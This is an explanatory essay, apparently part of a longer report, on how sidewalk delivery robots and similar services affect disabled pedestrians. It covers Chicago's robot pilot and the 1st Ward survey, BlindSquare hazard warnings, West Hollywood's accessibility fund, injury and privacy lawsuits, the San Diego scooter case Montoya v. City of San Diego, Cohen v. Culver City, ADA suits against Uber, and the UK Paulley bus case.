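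Disability advocates objected that robots sometimes stop in the middle of the sidewalk, block wheelchairs and walkers, and are confusing to meet at curb cuts and crosswalks, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026). The complaints about ramps and stopping also came up in Pittsburgh. The companies must report injuries to the city, but that requirement doesn't cover a robot that stops on a ramp and makes someone turn back without injuring them. City officials also review monthly reports from both companies. In March 2026 Robertson was still asking the city to release its data.

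### What 500 answers can establish

Early in 2026 Coco and Serve asked to expand throughout the 1st Ward, which includes Wicker Park and part of Logan Square. On 2 February the ward's alderman, Daniel La Spata, held an online meeting with both companies, where residents asked about accessibility, data collection and pedestrian safety. He then circulated an online survey, and on 10 February he announced in 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026) that 83.7% of respondents from the ward "strongly disagreed with having sidewalk robot deliveries expand further in the ward". He said neither company would expand, but Coco could keep its existing area east of Wood Street.

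Futurism's *You've Been Served* reports that the survey drew roughly 500 responses, so about 420 people strongly disagreed. A Chicago ward has about 55,000 residents. Futurism words the question slightly differently, as whether the robots should be allowed to operate beyond the eastern border of Wicker Park. Both wordings cover where robots may go but not how they should behave there, such as where to wait or how much room to leave.

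La Spata had good reason to take the answers seriously, because such a lopsided result is hard to dismiss even though people with strong feelings are the most likely to respond. The companies had to face questions in public before they expanded, which did not happen in Pittsburgh, and the decision went the way disability advocates wanted.

But the survey is weak evidence of what disabled people think. If one respondent in a hundred used a wheelchair, that would be five people, and moving all five from one side to the other would change the headline figure by one percentage point. Even if all five strongly disagreed and were a random sample of the ward's wheelchair users, the 95% confidence interval for the share who felt the same way would run from 48% to 100%. The published result also has no breakdown by disability. La Spata's newsletter groups together everyone whose concerns "related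 to safety, accessibility, other matters", so the 420 may include people who feared for a neighbour in a wheelchair as well as people who simply disliked the robots.

The same procedure would have let the robots in if most respondents had liked them, as they might have in San José. The five wheelchair users would then have been outvoted, however good their reasons. A larger survey of the same kind would not help, since wheelchair users would still be about one per cent of respondents. La Spata's office could have sought out disabled residents and reported their answers separately, or asked some of them to travel the proposed routes with a robot on the path. Either would have given the companies usable information as well as a yes or no. Cities also have duties under disability law that survey results cannot override.

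A ward is also an awkward unit for the decision. A wheelchair user who lives in the 1st Ward and works in the West Loop still meets robots near work, and so do people on the east side of Wood Street. La Spata's refusal did not stop the fleets from growing elsewhere. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reported in early December 2026 that Serve was expanding to Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, an area of the South Side with more than 48,000 residents. According to WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026), the pilot will end after May 2027 unless the City Council extends it.

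Large fleets also fail in a way that single robots can't. On 31 August 2026 a Chicago runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots clogging a sidewalk. The robots had been leaving their station for the day when what Coco called a deployment error made several reroute at once, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Someone in a wheelchair would probably have had to turn round. If a city sets rules only for individual robots, such as a speed limit or a minimum gap, every robot in such a cluster may comply with them.

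### What the companies offer in return

Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, made the companies' best argument when he told WBEZ that if people refuse the robot, the burrito will arrive in a car or truck instead. A car can kill a pedestrian much more easily than a Serve robot can, and a wheelchair user crossing the road benefits from lighter traffic like everyone else. La Spata accepted that deliveries add to congestion, but said he wanted to find other ways to deal with it.

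The argument holds only to the extent that robots replace cars. Some robot orders would otherwise have gone by bicycle, and some customers would have walked to the restaurant or cooked. Chicago set up its pilot partly to find out, and a count of the car trips avoided would support the companies' case better than another statement of principle. Even a good count would leave open the question of who bears the burden. Fewer cars benefit everyone on the street a little, but robots move the obstruction from the road, where drivers had to deal with it, to the sidewalk, where it mainly affects people who can't step around it.

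Operators also say the robots cause little trouble. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, Trevor Thomas, who manages the city's programme, told a reporter that complaints were infrequent. Occasionally somebody feels that a robot has treated them "brusquely", according to KIRO 7. This is evidence that most encounters there go smoothly, as researchers found in Flagstaff and elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about the worst encounters, because people complain only if they know whom to contact and think it worth the effort. Serve puts a customer service number on its robots in raised lettering and braille, but a blind pedestrian can read it only if the robot stays still long enough and she knows where to touch it.

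Disabled and older people who find it hard to leave home might be among those who gain most from delivery. *Robots Among Us* asked in 2022 whether robots could bring food and medicine to people without access to cars. The answer depends heavily on whether the customer can collect the order from the robot. A courier can climb the steps and hand over the bag, but a sidewalk robot usually waits outside for the customer to come down, open the lid and lift the bag out. The robot is useful to somebody who can manage that but not the trip to the shop, but it is worse than the courier it replaced for somebody who can't leave the flat. Chicago's customers can at least opt out of robot delivery in the apps, an option pedestrians don't have.

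### Warnings for blind pedestrians

The plan to share Coco's hazard data with BlindSquare, a spoken navigation app for blind people, is the companies' most direct attempt to benefit people who haven't ordered anything. When a Coco robot meets an obstacle, its software classifies the obstacle and sets how long it stays on the map. A toppled scooter might stay for six hours and roadworks for a week, or longer if the next robot finds them still there. BlindSquare users hear a warning about ten metres before they reach the obstacle. Gioino reports that the April 2026 launch covered all six of Coco's markets: Los Angeles, Miami, Chicago, Jersey City, and Helsinki and Turku in Finland.

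Ilkka Pirttimaa, who developed the app, says blind people are sometimes afraid to use sidewalks because of silent, badly parked e-scooters, and he would rather warn them than ban the scooters. The warnings seem to help people who can hear them and have room to go round. The map will have gaps, though. Users may hear about a scooter for the rest of the afternoon even if somebody picks it up after five minutes. They will hear nothing about one that falls over on a street no robot has used that day, so silence doesn't mean that the way is clear. Nothing in Gioino's account suggests that the app warns people about Coco's own robots.

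Users can also report that an obstacle is gone, which updates the maps Coco uses to route its deliveries. Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, calls this a feedback loop that makes things better for everyone. It is also accommodation work, since blind pedestrians would be checking a delivery company's map without pay, though here they at least get something in return.

In Helsinki, Coco and the traffic-signal maker Swarco are also working on a way for a robot waiting at a crossing to detect a crowd and request more time from the lights. Ackerman needed those extra seconds on Forbes Avenue. But as Hansen describes it, the trigger is the number of people waiting, so a single slow walker at an otherwise empty crossing would not set it off. An engineer could presumably make the trigger depend on the speed of the slowest person, if the robot could recognise that person. Swarco has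 already built a simpler feature that lets robots "press" the crossing button electronically, and it later gave BlindSquare users the same ability.

### Robots that pay for ramps

West Hollywood now requires Serve and Coco to pay $4 of advertising revenue per robot per day, or $1,460 a year for a robot used every day. This money, the annual fees and any fines go into a fund for accessibility improvements. A December 2025 report to the city estimated that it could raise $40,000 to $80,000 a year. If a curb ramp costs, say, $10,000, that would pay for four to eight ramps a year.

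This comes closer than the other benefits to compensating the right people. Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. With a ring-fenced fund, the winners do pay something, for roughly the group that loses. But a new ramp on one street does not help someone blocked by a robot on another, and a blind person may have little use for it. The companies also benefit from the ramps they help fund. In Serve Robotics' *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone*, an employee lists the company's own robots among those that benefit from ramps built for wheelchair users. And a city that earns money from each robot has a reason to want more of them, which may make it slower to cap the fleet.

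Other cities are mostly interested in the revenue. Los Angeles already charges operators flat permit fees, and officials are considering a charge for every trip, according to LAist's *Delivery bots*. A per-trip fee would at least rise with the number of people's encounters with the robots. Councilwoman Eunisses Hernandez, who got the council to revisit the rules, also wants to know how much the companies earn from advertising.

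Companies can also compensate cities with data, which is less expensive for them. Robot.com recorded about 35,000 data points on sidewalks in one year, including dips and heaves that are hazardous for wheelchairs, and Washington, D.C. requires it to share this data. The three ramps on Abbot Kinney Boulevard appear to be the only case where a city used the robots' data to improve access. Those ramps suited both the robots and wheelchair users. But a map of the robots' difficulties would not show places that are difficult only for wheelchair users, such as a path wide enough for a robot but too narrow for a power wheelchair.

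### Injuries and the courts

None of this helps someone a robot has already hurt. Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, is suing Starship for negligence and a defective product over an incident on the Tempe campus on 22 September 2023, when she was 73. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) describes her complaint, filed in Maricopa County Superior Court. Perez alleges that a robot crossed in front of her, then suddenly reversed as she tried to walk behind it, hit her lower leg and knocked her down, causing permanent injuries.

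Arizona law requires a delivery robot's operator to have an agent who monitors it and can take control. Perez's lawyers have therefore named an unknown remote operator as well as the company. They allege that this person either failed to step in or steered the robot backwards into her. They also allege that Starship used the campus as a testing ground for its self-driving technology. No ruling or settlement had been reported by early December 2026.

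*Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Jersey City cyclist who broke his collarbone in October 2025 planned to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company. Unlike in Perez's case, no filing had been reported by December. The robot belonged to Avride, which delivers for Uber Eats in the city. According to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center, it appeared to leave the scene immediately, until a bystander stopped it. Avride says its robots do not need continuous oversight. If so, it is unclear who would have noticed the injured man if nobody had been walking past.

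A lawsuit gives a non-user some power over an operator, because the company has to answer her even if she has no votes or followers. But negligence law generally compensates people only for damage. Perez may recover her medical costs and lost wages if she proves her case, whereas a wheelchair user who gives up on a route because robots keep blocking it has no medical bill to show. In October 2026, people in Chicago brought two class actions accusing Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue without showing injury beyond the violation itself, so a Chicagoan may have an easier case against an operator for scanning her face than for blocking her path.

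### Keeping robots out

Some cities have preferred few robots or none. In San Francisco, Supervisor Norman Yee proposed a complete ban in 2017, out of concern for older people, disabled people and children. That December the Board of Supervisors chose instead to issue permits for testing only, with a limit of three robots per company and nine citywide. The robots had to stay in industrial districts with little foot traffic, with a human close by. Toronto's 2021 ban applied to automated or remote-controlled machines that carry no passengers and don't run on muscle power. Without the exception for machines that carry passengers, it might have covered some power wheelchairs. The council intended the ban to last until Ontario set up its own pilot.

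More recently, the city council in Glendale, California, voted 3–2 for a moratorium on delivery robots until it could learn who was operating them and what effect they were having (Restaurant Business, *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*). Councilman Dan Brotman told LAist that the robots had "just appeared out of nowhere". By contrast, Culver City, also near Los Angeles, approved a one-year pilot in August 2026 (City of Culver City, *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026*, 2026).

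A ban protects people like Chaney without relying on a robot to predict where they are going, and it works equally well for groups too small to show up in a survey. But it is crude, because it excludes robots that reliably give way along with those that don't. It also ends any benefit the robots gave their customers, some of whom are disabled. San Francisco's compromise of nine robots in quiet industrial streets could show whether the machines work, but not how they affect a crowded sidewalk, which was Yee's original worry.

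### The robot outside the animal shelter

While San Francisco was debating delivery robots, an animal shelter there, the San Francisco SPCA, was using a rented security robot to patrol its car park and the sidewalk around it. The robot, made by Knightscope, was about five feet tall. People had been living in tents nearby. The shelter's president, Jennifer Scarlett, told the *San Francisco Business Times* that needles, tents and bikes had made the sidewalks impossible to use, and that she found the robot easier to get round than an encampment. After the patrols began, the shelter noticed fewer tents and fewer car break-ins. It said it had wanted to protect its staff and property and had not meant to drive homeless people away. The shelter had no permit for the robot to use the sidewalk, so in December 2017 the city ordered it to keep the robot off or face fines of up to $1,000 a day. After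 a public outcry, the shelter gave the robot up.

Non-users wanted opposite things here. The people in the tents had not agreed to the robot and, if it did drive them off, lost a place to sleep. Other passers-by may have welcomed the result, including any wheelchair user the tents had blocked. Requiring a robot to serve "pedestrians" or "the public" is therefore not enough, because a company can satisfy some of them by using the robot to move others along. The city's order didn't settle this conflict because it was based on a missing permit, an objection that wouldn't have applied to a shelter that had one.

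Kristen Thomasen, a Canadian legal scholar, addresses this problem in *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space* (2020). Thomasen argues that rules for robots also change the space the robots use, and can favour some of the people in it over others. Lawmakers tend to treat such rules as rules about machines, covering their weight, speed and insurance. But a permit gives a private business a recognised claim to part of a shared place, and people who can pay for the service, or whom the robots are there to protect, may end up with more of that place than others. Thomasen concludes that a robot's entry into a public space should never take priority over people's shared access to it, and that where a robot makes a space more accessible, the law should not let only some people benefit.

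The arrival of cars on American streets offers a precedent. Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) describes how pedestrians once used the whole road, until the motor industry and its allies campaigned in the 1910s and 1920s to confine them to crossings and to ridicule those who strayed as "jaywalkers". The rules were partly about safety, but they also determined who had priority in the street. Nobody has yet proposed penalising people for walking slowly in front of delivery robots. But Pennsylvania law classes the robots as pedestrians, and the commenters who blamed Chaney for the collision already seemed to think he was in the robot's way.

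Thomasen's first conclusion is more plausible as a rule about conflicts than when taken literally. Under such a rule, a robot may use the sidewalk as long as it gives way to people when there isn't room for both, which would allow Serve's robots if they do what the company promises. The literal reading could rule out nearly every sidewalk robot, because each takes up room that a person could have used. Café tables, parked bicycles and couriers' trolleys do too, and cities allow them. The second conclusion is relevant to BlindSquare, whose warnings reach only people who use that app where Coco delivers. Coco could satisfy this conclusion by publishing the hazard data for any navigation app to use, and a city could make that a condition of the permit.

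## San Diego: rental scooters and the duty to keep sidewalks accessible

Negligence law does little for a wheelchair user whom a robot blocks but doesn't hurt. Disability law protects access, so she might be able to sue without being hurt. No court seems to have decided such a case over a delivery robot, but four disabled people in San Diego brought one over rental scooters. Much of that case concerned whether the city or the scooter companies were legally responsible for the obstruction.

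### One city and six companies

Alex Montoya was born without arms or a right leg and uses prosthetic limbs. He chose to live in downtown San Diego's East Village because he could get around there without a car. Then dockless scooters arrived, which customers rent through an app and leave wherever the ride ends. Montoya told LAist that he had to constantly watch for people riding them on the sidewalk, because he couldn't get out of the way quickly with a prosthetic leg. California law already prohibited riding scooters on sidewalks and parking them where they blocked the way.

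On 9 January 2019 Montoya, Rex Shirley, Philip Pressel and Aaron Gresson filed a proposed class action for people with mobility or visual impairments. In its *Class Action Complaint*, Disability Rights California accused San Diego of letting private companies "appropriate the public commons for their own profit". By March the defendants were the city, Bird, Lime, Razor, Wheels, Lyft and Uber (which then rented out bikes and scooters as JUMP). The plaintiffs wanted a court order to keep the companies off the sidewalks altogether.

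The plaintiffs sued the city under Title II of the ADA, which forbids state and local governments to exclude disabled people from their services, programmes or activities. They sued the companies under Title III, which forbids discrimination by private businesses that own, lease or operate a "place of public accommodation", such as a restaurant or a shop. They also brought claims under the federal Rehabilitation Act and several California laws.

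All the defendants asked Judge Jeffrey Miller of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a breach of the law. On 21 January 2020, Miller allowed every claim against the city to proceed and dismissed every claim against the companies (*Montoya v. City of San Diego*, 2020, 434 F. Supp. 3d 830).

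| Law | Claim against the city | Claim against the companies |
|---|---|---|
| ADA Title II and Rehabilitation Act | Went on | None |
| ADA Title III | None | Dismissed: a sidewalk is not a place of public accommodation |
| California Disabled Persons Act | Went on, without damages | Dismissed: no breach of an accessibility standard, and no control over the customers |
| California Unruh Civil Rights Act | Went on, without damages | Dismissed: no ADA violation or intent to discriminate, and the plaintiffs were not customers |
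| California rules for state-funded programmes | Went on | Dismissed permanently: no sign of enough state funding |
| California rules for publicly funded buildings and sidewalks | Went on | None |

### Why the city had to answer

San Diego argued that it had not excluded anyone, because riders had left the scooters in the way and the companies had failed to stop them. Miller was not persuaded, because the city is responsible for keeping its sidewalks accessible. He relied on *Barden v. City of Sacramento* (2002), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that maintaining sidewalks is a normal function of a city and so comes under Title II. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, agreed in *Frame v. City of Arlington* (2011) that a sidewalk is a public service. The judges reasoned that when a city needlessly builds an inaccessible sidewalk,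 disabled people lose a safe way to travel and a traditional place for public assembly.

In *Barden*, the court applied Title II to sidewalks even though no federal regulation specifically covered them. A plaintiff who finds a robot in her way therefore doesn't have to wait for a federal regulation on robots before suing.

The San Diego plaintiffs alleged that the city had done nothing to control the number of scooters and was slow to deal with complaints. They suggested remedies such as separate lanes and tickets for offenders. Miller concluded that the city may have excluded disabled people through "thoughtlessness" and "inaction", words he took from earlier ADA cases. On that reasoning, the plaintiffs did not have to show that the city meant to harm them.

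The city also claimed immunity under a California law that protects public bodies from lawsuits over certain policy choices, including how much policing to provide. Miller held that a state immunity cannot bar a federal civil rights claim. But he accepted that the immunity ruled out damages under the Disabled Persons Act and the Unruh Act, so under those two laws the plaintiffs could win only a declaration or an order requiring the city to change its conduct.

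### Why the companies did not

The Title III claim depended on treating the sidewalk as a shop. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had in effect turned it into their showroom by displaying, renting out and storing scooters there. Miller called the argument novel but unpersuasive. He noted that the businesses listed in Title III are physical places where people go for goods or services, and that sidewalks are not among them. He also questioned where the entrance to a shop covering all of San Diego would be, and whether its boundaries would shift whenever someone moved a scooter.

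Even if the sidewalk had counted as a place of public accommodation, nothing in the complaint showed that the companies owned, leased or operated it. The plaintiffs also weren't complaining that a company had refused to rent them a scooter. Title III mainly protects people who want what a business offers, so almost any non-user who, like Montoya, only wanted to get past the scooters would face this second problem.

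Some of the reasons for dismissing the California claims would not help a robot company. The Disabled Persons Act gives disabled people a right to the "full and free use" of sidewalks. The plaintiffs tried to show a breach by citing building standards for a sidewalk's surface, width and slope, but Miller did not see how those standards related to a scooter left on the sidewalk. He also refused to hold the companies liable for the actions of customers they did not control.

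The plaintiffs had pointed to *Ruiz v. Musclewood Investment Properties* (2018), in which a guard dog got out through an open gate and went for a man's guide dog six times in four months. The man had to change his route, and his guide dog could no longer work reliably. A California appeals court let him sue under the Disabled Persons Act. Miller thought the case was different because the guard dog's owner had failed to restrain its own animal, whereas careless customers had left the scooters lying about. A delivery robot is much more like the guard dog, because its operator decides where it goes and waits, and can't blame a customer for leaving it on a ramp.

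### How the case ended

Miller allowed the plaintiffs to amend most of their claims against the companies, though he thought it "pellucid" that the Title III claim could not succeed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Montoya v. City of San Diego*, the plaintiffs filed a new complaint in April 2020 against the city alone. That October they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have taken effect before trial. The court refused in March 2021 because they had waited nearly two years to ask and had shown inconvenience but not irreparable harm.

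On 9 June 2021 the court also refused to certify a class. In a class action a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so a judge must be able to tell who those people are. Seyfarth, a law firm that had represented Lyft in the case, summarises the court's reasons in its *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022). The proposed class had no time limit, and the plaintiffs had not explained what they meant by the "obstructive presence" of a scooter. They had also testified that they could get round the vehicles. The court reasoned that what obstructs one person may not obstruct another.

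That is true, but it makes it hard for disabled people to sue together, because their disabilities differ. A minimum clear width, like those in sidewalk standards, would have given the court one test for wheelchair users, since a scooter either leaves that much room or it doesn't. It would have been less useful for a blind person who trips over a scooter on a wide path. The plaintiffs then proposed separate groups for people with mobility and visual impairments. In October the court refused this too, because of concerns about how class members would hear about the case and whether they would give up claims for damages.

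The parties settled on 1 February 2022, so no court decided whether San Diego had broken the ADA. Disability Rights California's *Montoya et al. v. City of San Diego et al* gives the terms. The city already had a contractor who recorded, moved and impounded badly parked scooters. It agreed to pay for more hours of this work each day and to adjust the schedule using suggestions from the plaintiffs, among others. It also agreed to give hotels leaflets on the scooter rules and to make the information on its website easier to find.

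This is far less than the ban the plaintiffs sought. They may have had more influence earlier, since the city council passed its first detailed scooter ordinance in May 2019, four months after they sued. The ordinance required permits, restricted parking, and made companies use geofencing, or location-based controls, in three busy pedestrian areas. San Diego might have regulated scooters anyway, but the lawsuit gave it another reason to.

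The ordinance gave companies three hours to collect a badly parked scooter after the city notified them. That is a long time for someone who needs the ramp it blocks, but the scooter will usually still be there when somebody comes to collect it. The same rule would be useless for robots, because a robot waiting on a ramp would be gone before anyone had finished reporting it. A city therefore has to specify in advance where robots may not stop.

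### A car show in front of a curb ramp

The leading case on temporary obstruction by a private party is the Ninth Circuit's *William Cohen v. City of Culver City* (2014). In May 2011, Cohen, an elderly man with dementia who walked with a cane, was staying at a hotel in Culver City while the city and a local club, the Exchange Club, held a car show in the surrounding streets. A vendor's golf cart, tables and large canopy completely blocked the kerb ramp outside the hotel. Cohen tried to walk round them, stepped up over the kerb and fell on his face. Another ramp was about 20 yards away, but no sign directed him to it.

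The trial court ruled for the city because of that second ramp, but two of the three appeal judges disagreed. They accepted that a city may send disabled people by a "marginally longer route" while it is upgrading old sidewalks, since it can't reasonably rebuild every corner at once. But Culver City already had a ramp there and had let a vendor block it. Requiring vendors to set up a few feet to one side would have been no extra burden. Judge Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the ADA requires a city's sidewalks to be accessible as a whole and that a ramp 20 yards away was enough.

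Emily Ackerman's experience on Forbes Avenue was very similar, including the second ramp that she didn't think of. That ramp would not excuse the city under the majority's reasoning. But Pennsylvania is outside the Ninth Circuit, so a court there could prefer Rawlinson's view.

In a separate, unpublished ruling in *Cohen*, the judges also revived Cohen's claim against the Exchange Club, a private organisation, under California's Disabled Persons Act, though not his Unruh Act claim. Robot operators in California are therefore more exposed under the Disabled Persons Act than under the ADA.

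### A robot that moves on after two minutes

Suppose a delivery robot waits on a ramp for two minutes and then crosses the road. Federal regulations require a city to keep accessible features in working order, and the official guidance allows temporary obstructions only for a reasonable time. Neither the guidance nor *Cohen* sets that limit in minutes, and the judges in *Cohen* left the question to a jury. If the robot did this only once, the city would very probably win a lawsuit over it. Even in the San Diego case, Miller stressed that the plaintiffs were not complaining merely of "isolated, infrequent, or temporary" barriers.

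The city's position is weaker if robots repeatedly block the sidewalk. In *Chapman v. Pier 1 Imports*, a Title III case, a man found a shop's aisles blocked by merchandise, display racks or ladders on eleven visits. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Keeping Clear of ADA Accessible Route Claims*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the shop's defence that the obstructions were only temporary.

If 20 robots a day each wait two minutes on the same ramp, at different times, they block it for 40 minutes. Over a 12-hour day, that is about 5.6% of the time. A wheelchair user who crosses there twice a day, at random moments, has this chance of finding it blocked at least once in a five-day week:

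1 − (1 − 40/720)¹⁰ ≈ 0.44

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on whether a court considers each stop separately or adds them up. An operator with a small share of the robots could truthfully say that its own machines are rarely in the way, so the total is mainly a problem for the city.

A plaintiff in Chicago would have to show more, because the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, has required more than an isolated act of negligence by an employee under an almost identical regulation. The judges in *Cohen* doubted that this was right, but thought Cohen might meet the requirement anyway, because Culver City's agreement with the Exchange Club did not mention disabled access and a jury could see that as a "systemic problem". A permit that allows a fleet of robots without mentioning ramps has the same defect. Avoiding it is especially important for Culver City, which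 approved its own delivery robot pilot in August 2026.

*Cohen* offers a second argument that doesn't depend on how long the obstruction lasts. Title II requires cities to make reasonable modifications, much as British law requires reasonable adjustments, and the judges thought a jury could find that failing to take "simple, low-cost" steps was discrimination. This argument suits robots better because even a brief obstruction can matter. A two-minute wait may be nothing to someone on the sidewalk, but a few seconds mattered to Ackerman, who was in the road as the walk signal was ending. A rule against robots waiting on ramps would be a simple, cheap modification.

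A plaintiff seeking damages under Title II has to prove "deliberate indifference", meaning that the city knew that harm to her rights was substantially likely and failed to act. Complaints could help prove that the city knew. If the incident reports that Josh Robertson gathered in Chicago reached city officials, for example, they would find it harder to deny knowing. She would also have to prove that the robot was there, even though it leaves no trace on the street. The operator's location records might settle this if a court ordered the company to hand them over.

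A Pennsylvania city might reply that state law forbids it to regulate how robots operate, but Miller's reasoning about immunity suggests that a state law would not excuse a breach of the ADA. The state is also a public body under Title II, so a plaintiff might do better to sue the transport department that authorises the operators.

This reasoning is by analogy. As far as published reports show, no court had decided an ADA claim over a delivery robot by early December 2026. Trudy Perez's suit against Starship in Arizona is about an injury and a defective product. *Montoya* is a trial court's ruling on a motion to dismiss, which other judges may find persuasive but need not follow.

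### Who should be liable

There is a good case for holding the city liable. A blind pedestrian who walks into a scooter may not know which company owns it, but she knows which city she is in. The city can also set one rule for every operator before the scooters arrive. And if it could escape its duty to keep sidewalks accessible by letting a private company use them, that duty would offer little protection.

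On the other hand, the city didn't put the machine there and doesn't profit much from it. In San Diego, the public paid a contractor to deal with a problem caused by the companies' business, although the ordinance made the companies pay for impounding. Judges are also not well placed to decide how many hours a contractor should work. And a city that fears lawsuits may ban robots, which would please some disabled residents and disappoint others who rely on deliveries.

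Making the companies liable puts the cost on whoever can most easily prevent the problem. This argument was only moderately strong for scooters, because a company can warn its customers but can't park for them. It is much stronger for robots, because the operator can probably use a software update to change where the whole fleet waits. The main objection is that Title III is poorly suited to these cases. If a private object on a sidewalk were enough for a claim, a café sign or a badly placed bin could also lead to a federal lawsuit. A jury might also demand something different from an operator that had followed its permit exactly.

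A narrower duty would avoid most of this. Congress or a state could make operators liable for blocking ramps and crossings with machines they control, which would exclude the café sign and most rented scooters. Until then, cities can put the duty in the permit and attach penalties, as West Hollywood has done. But normally only the city can enforce permit penalties, and the money doesn't go to the person who was stuck. A city could at least require operators to record every obstruction complaint and publish the outcomes. *Equitable and Accessible Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (City of San Diego, 2026), a March 2026 letter to the city, proposes something similar for the driverless taxi company Waymo, including annual reports to the city council on disability complaints, but it mostly concerns passengers.

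### Disabled passengers and the ADA

Passengers generally have a much clearer claim. The Department of Justice sued Uber under Title III on 11 September 2025, alleging that Uber and its drivers routinely refuse people with service animals or folding wheelchairs and impose charges that the law forbids (Department of Justice, *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, 2026). On 5 March 2026 the court declined to dismiss the case.

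Uber argued that it was a technology company, not a transport company, and blamed its drivers. The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026) reports that neither argument worked at this stage. The court found it plausible that Uber controlled its drivers enough to be liable for their actions. In San Diego, Uber was among the companies that escaped liability for what scooter customers did. The outcomes differ partly because Uber has control over its drivers, and partly because Title III expressly covers businesses that mainly transport people. That provision doesn't cover a company that delivers food, and the pedestrians it obstructs aren't seeking transport.

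In an earlier case, the Justice Department sued Uber over the fee it charged passengers who took more than a few minutes to reach the car, including people whose disabilities slowed them down. Uber settled by agreeing to waive the fee for anyone who certified online that they needed more time, and more than 65,000 users shared several million dollars in compensation. A slow pedestrian may also need more time from a delivery robot, but she is not the operator's customer and has no account where she can record that need.

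Even so, customers do not always win. The Congressional Research Service found three cases that went to trial over the lack of wheelchair-accessible cars, and Uber or Lyft won all three. The ADA does not require companies to buy accessible cars, and the judges thought the plaintiffs' proposed changes would cost too much for the little they were likely to achieve. One court also held that plaintiffs must propose concrete changes and cannot ask a company to experiment until something works. Non-users who want a robot to behave differently might have to meet the same requirement, which a specific request such as "don't wait on the ramp" would satisfy.

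On 20 August 2026, Nevada's transport regulator approved driverless taxi fleets of up to 1,000 vehicles each for Waymo and Uber's subsidiary Aviari, and up to 5,000 for Tesla (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). Six days later Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate from New York, asked the regulator to halt Waymo's rollout. Her power wheelchair weighs 388 pounds and doesn't fold, and she can't transfer to a car seat. Corbin Girnus's *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (2026) reports that Nevada lets a company without accessible vehicles direct passengers to another provider, "if available". The regulator said it would check this before issuing the final permit, and Waymo said it would comply.

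In a statement to Girnus's outlet, the *Nevada Current*, the regulator also said that only a party to the application could challenge the decision with the agency, and that anyone else would have to go to court. Streetsblog's *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (2026) disputes this, reporting that state law allows petitions within 15 days of a decision. If the regulator is right, even people who want to use the service have no say in its approval, and neither do pedestrians who have to cross in front of the cars.

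Brickl also fears that Waymo will take business from the few accessible vehicles in Las Vegas until they disappear, which would hurt wheelchair users who never ride with Waymo. Title III offers no obvious remedy, since Waymo would not be refusing them anything. In Portland, Oregon, Tom Stenson of a disability rights group asked the city council to look after both passengers and pedestrians. Disability Rights Oregon's *Statement on Waymo Driverless Cars in Portland* quotes him as wanting guaranteed accessible rides and cars that reliably recognise wheelchair users in crosswalks.

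The October 2026 privacy suits against Coco and Serve in Chicago also came from customers. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* that the two named plaintiffs allege the robots scanned their faces and hands when they collected their food orders. The companies deny collecting biometric data or identifying people. The complaints also allege that the robots scan passersby on the sidewalk, who have not given the written consent that the Illinois privacy law requires.

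## The Wetherby to Leeds bus: two passengers who need one space

A disabled passenger usually has a clearer legal claim than a pedestrian, but another passenger may already be using the space they need. On 24 February 2012 Doug Paulley, who uses a wheelchair, tried to board a bus from Wetherby to Leeds, in the north of England. He planned to catch a train in Leeds and meet his parents for lunch. The bus had a ramp and a single wheelchair space, which a woman was using for a pushchair with a sleeping child in it. The driver asked her to fold the pushchair and move. She said it didn't fold, and stayed where she was. Paulley offered to fold his wheelchair and take an ordinary seat, but the driver refused because there was no safe way to secure the wheelchair on a winding route.

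Paulley waited about 20 minutes for the next bus, missed his train and arrived an hour late. He often travelled by bus, and this had never happened to him. The driver had followed the policy of his employer, a subsidiary of FirstGroup, whose companies ran about 6,300 buses. Under this policy, drivers asked other passengers to give up the space, and if somebody refused, the wheelchair user had to wait for the next bus. The published policy then included a line saying that wheelchairs did not have priority over buggies. FirstGroup had dropped that line by the time of the trial, but it still relied on passengers' goodwill. Paulley sued, and the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *FirstGroup Plc (Respondent) v Paulley (Appellant)* (2017) ended the dispute nearly five years after the journey.

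### The test in the Equality Act

Under the Equality Act 2010, a company that serves the public discriminates against a disabled person if it fails to make reasonable adjustments for them. To decide whether it has failed, a court first identifies a "provision, criterion or practice", which is roughly a rule or habit that the company applies to everyone. The trial judge thought FirstGroup's practice was to ask a passenger to leave the wheelchair space and then do nothing more. In *FirstGroup plc v Paulley* (2014), the Court of Appeal pointed out that asking was already a concession to wheelchair users, since drivers didn't ask anyone to move for a passenger with heavy luggage. It took the underlying practice to be first come, first served. FirstGroup had never quite run its buses that way, but this starting point let the court ask whether the company had adjusted the practice enough.

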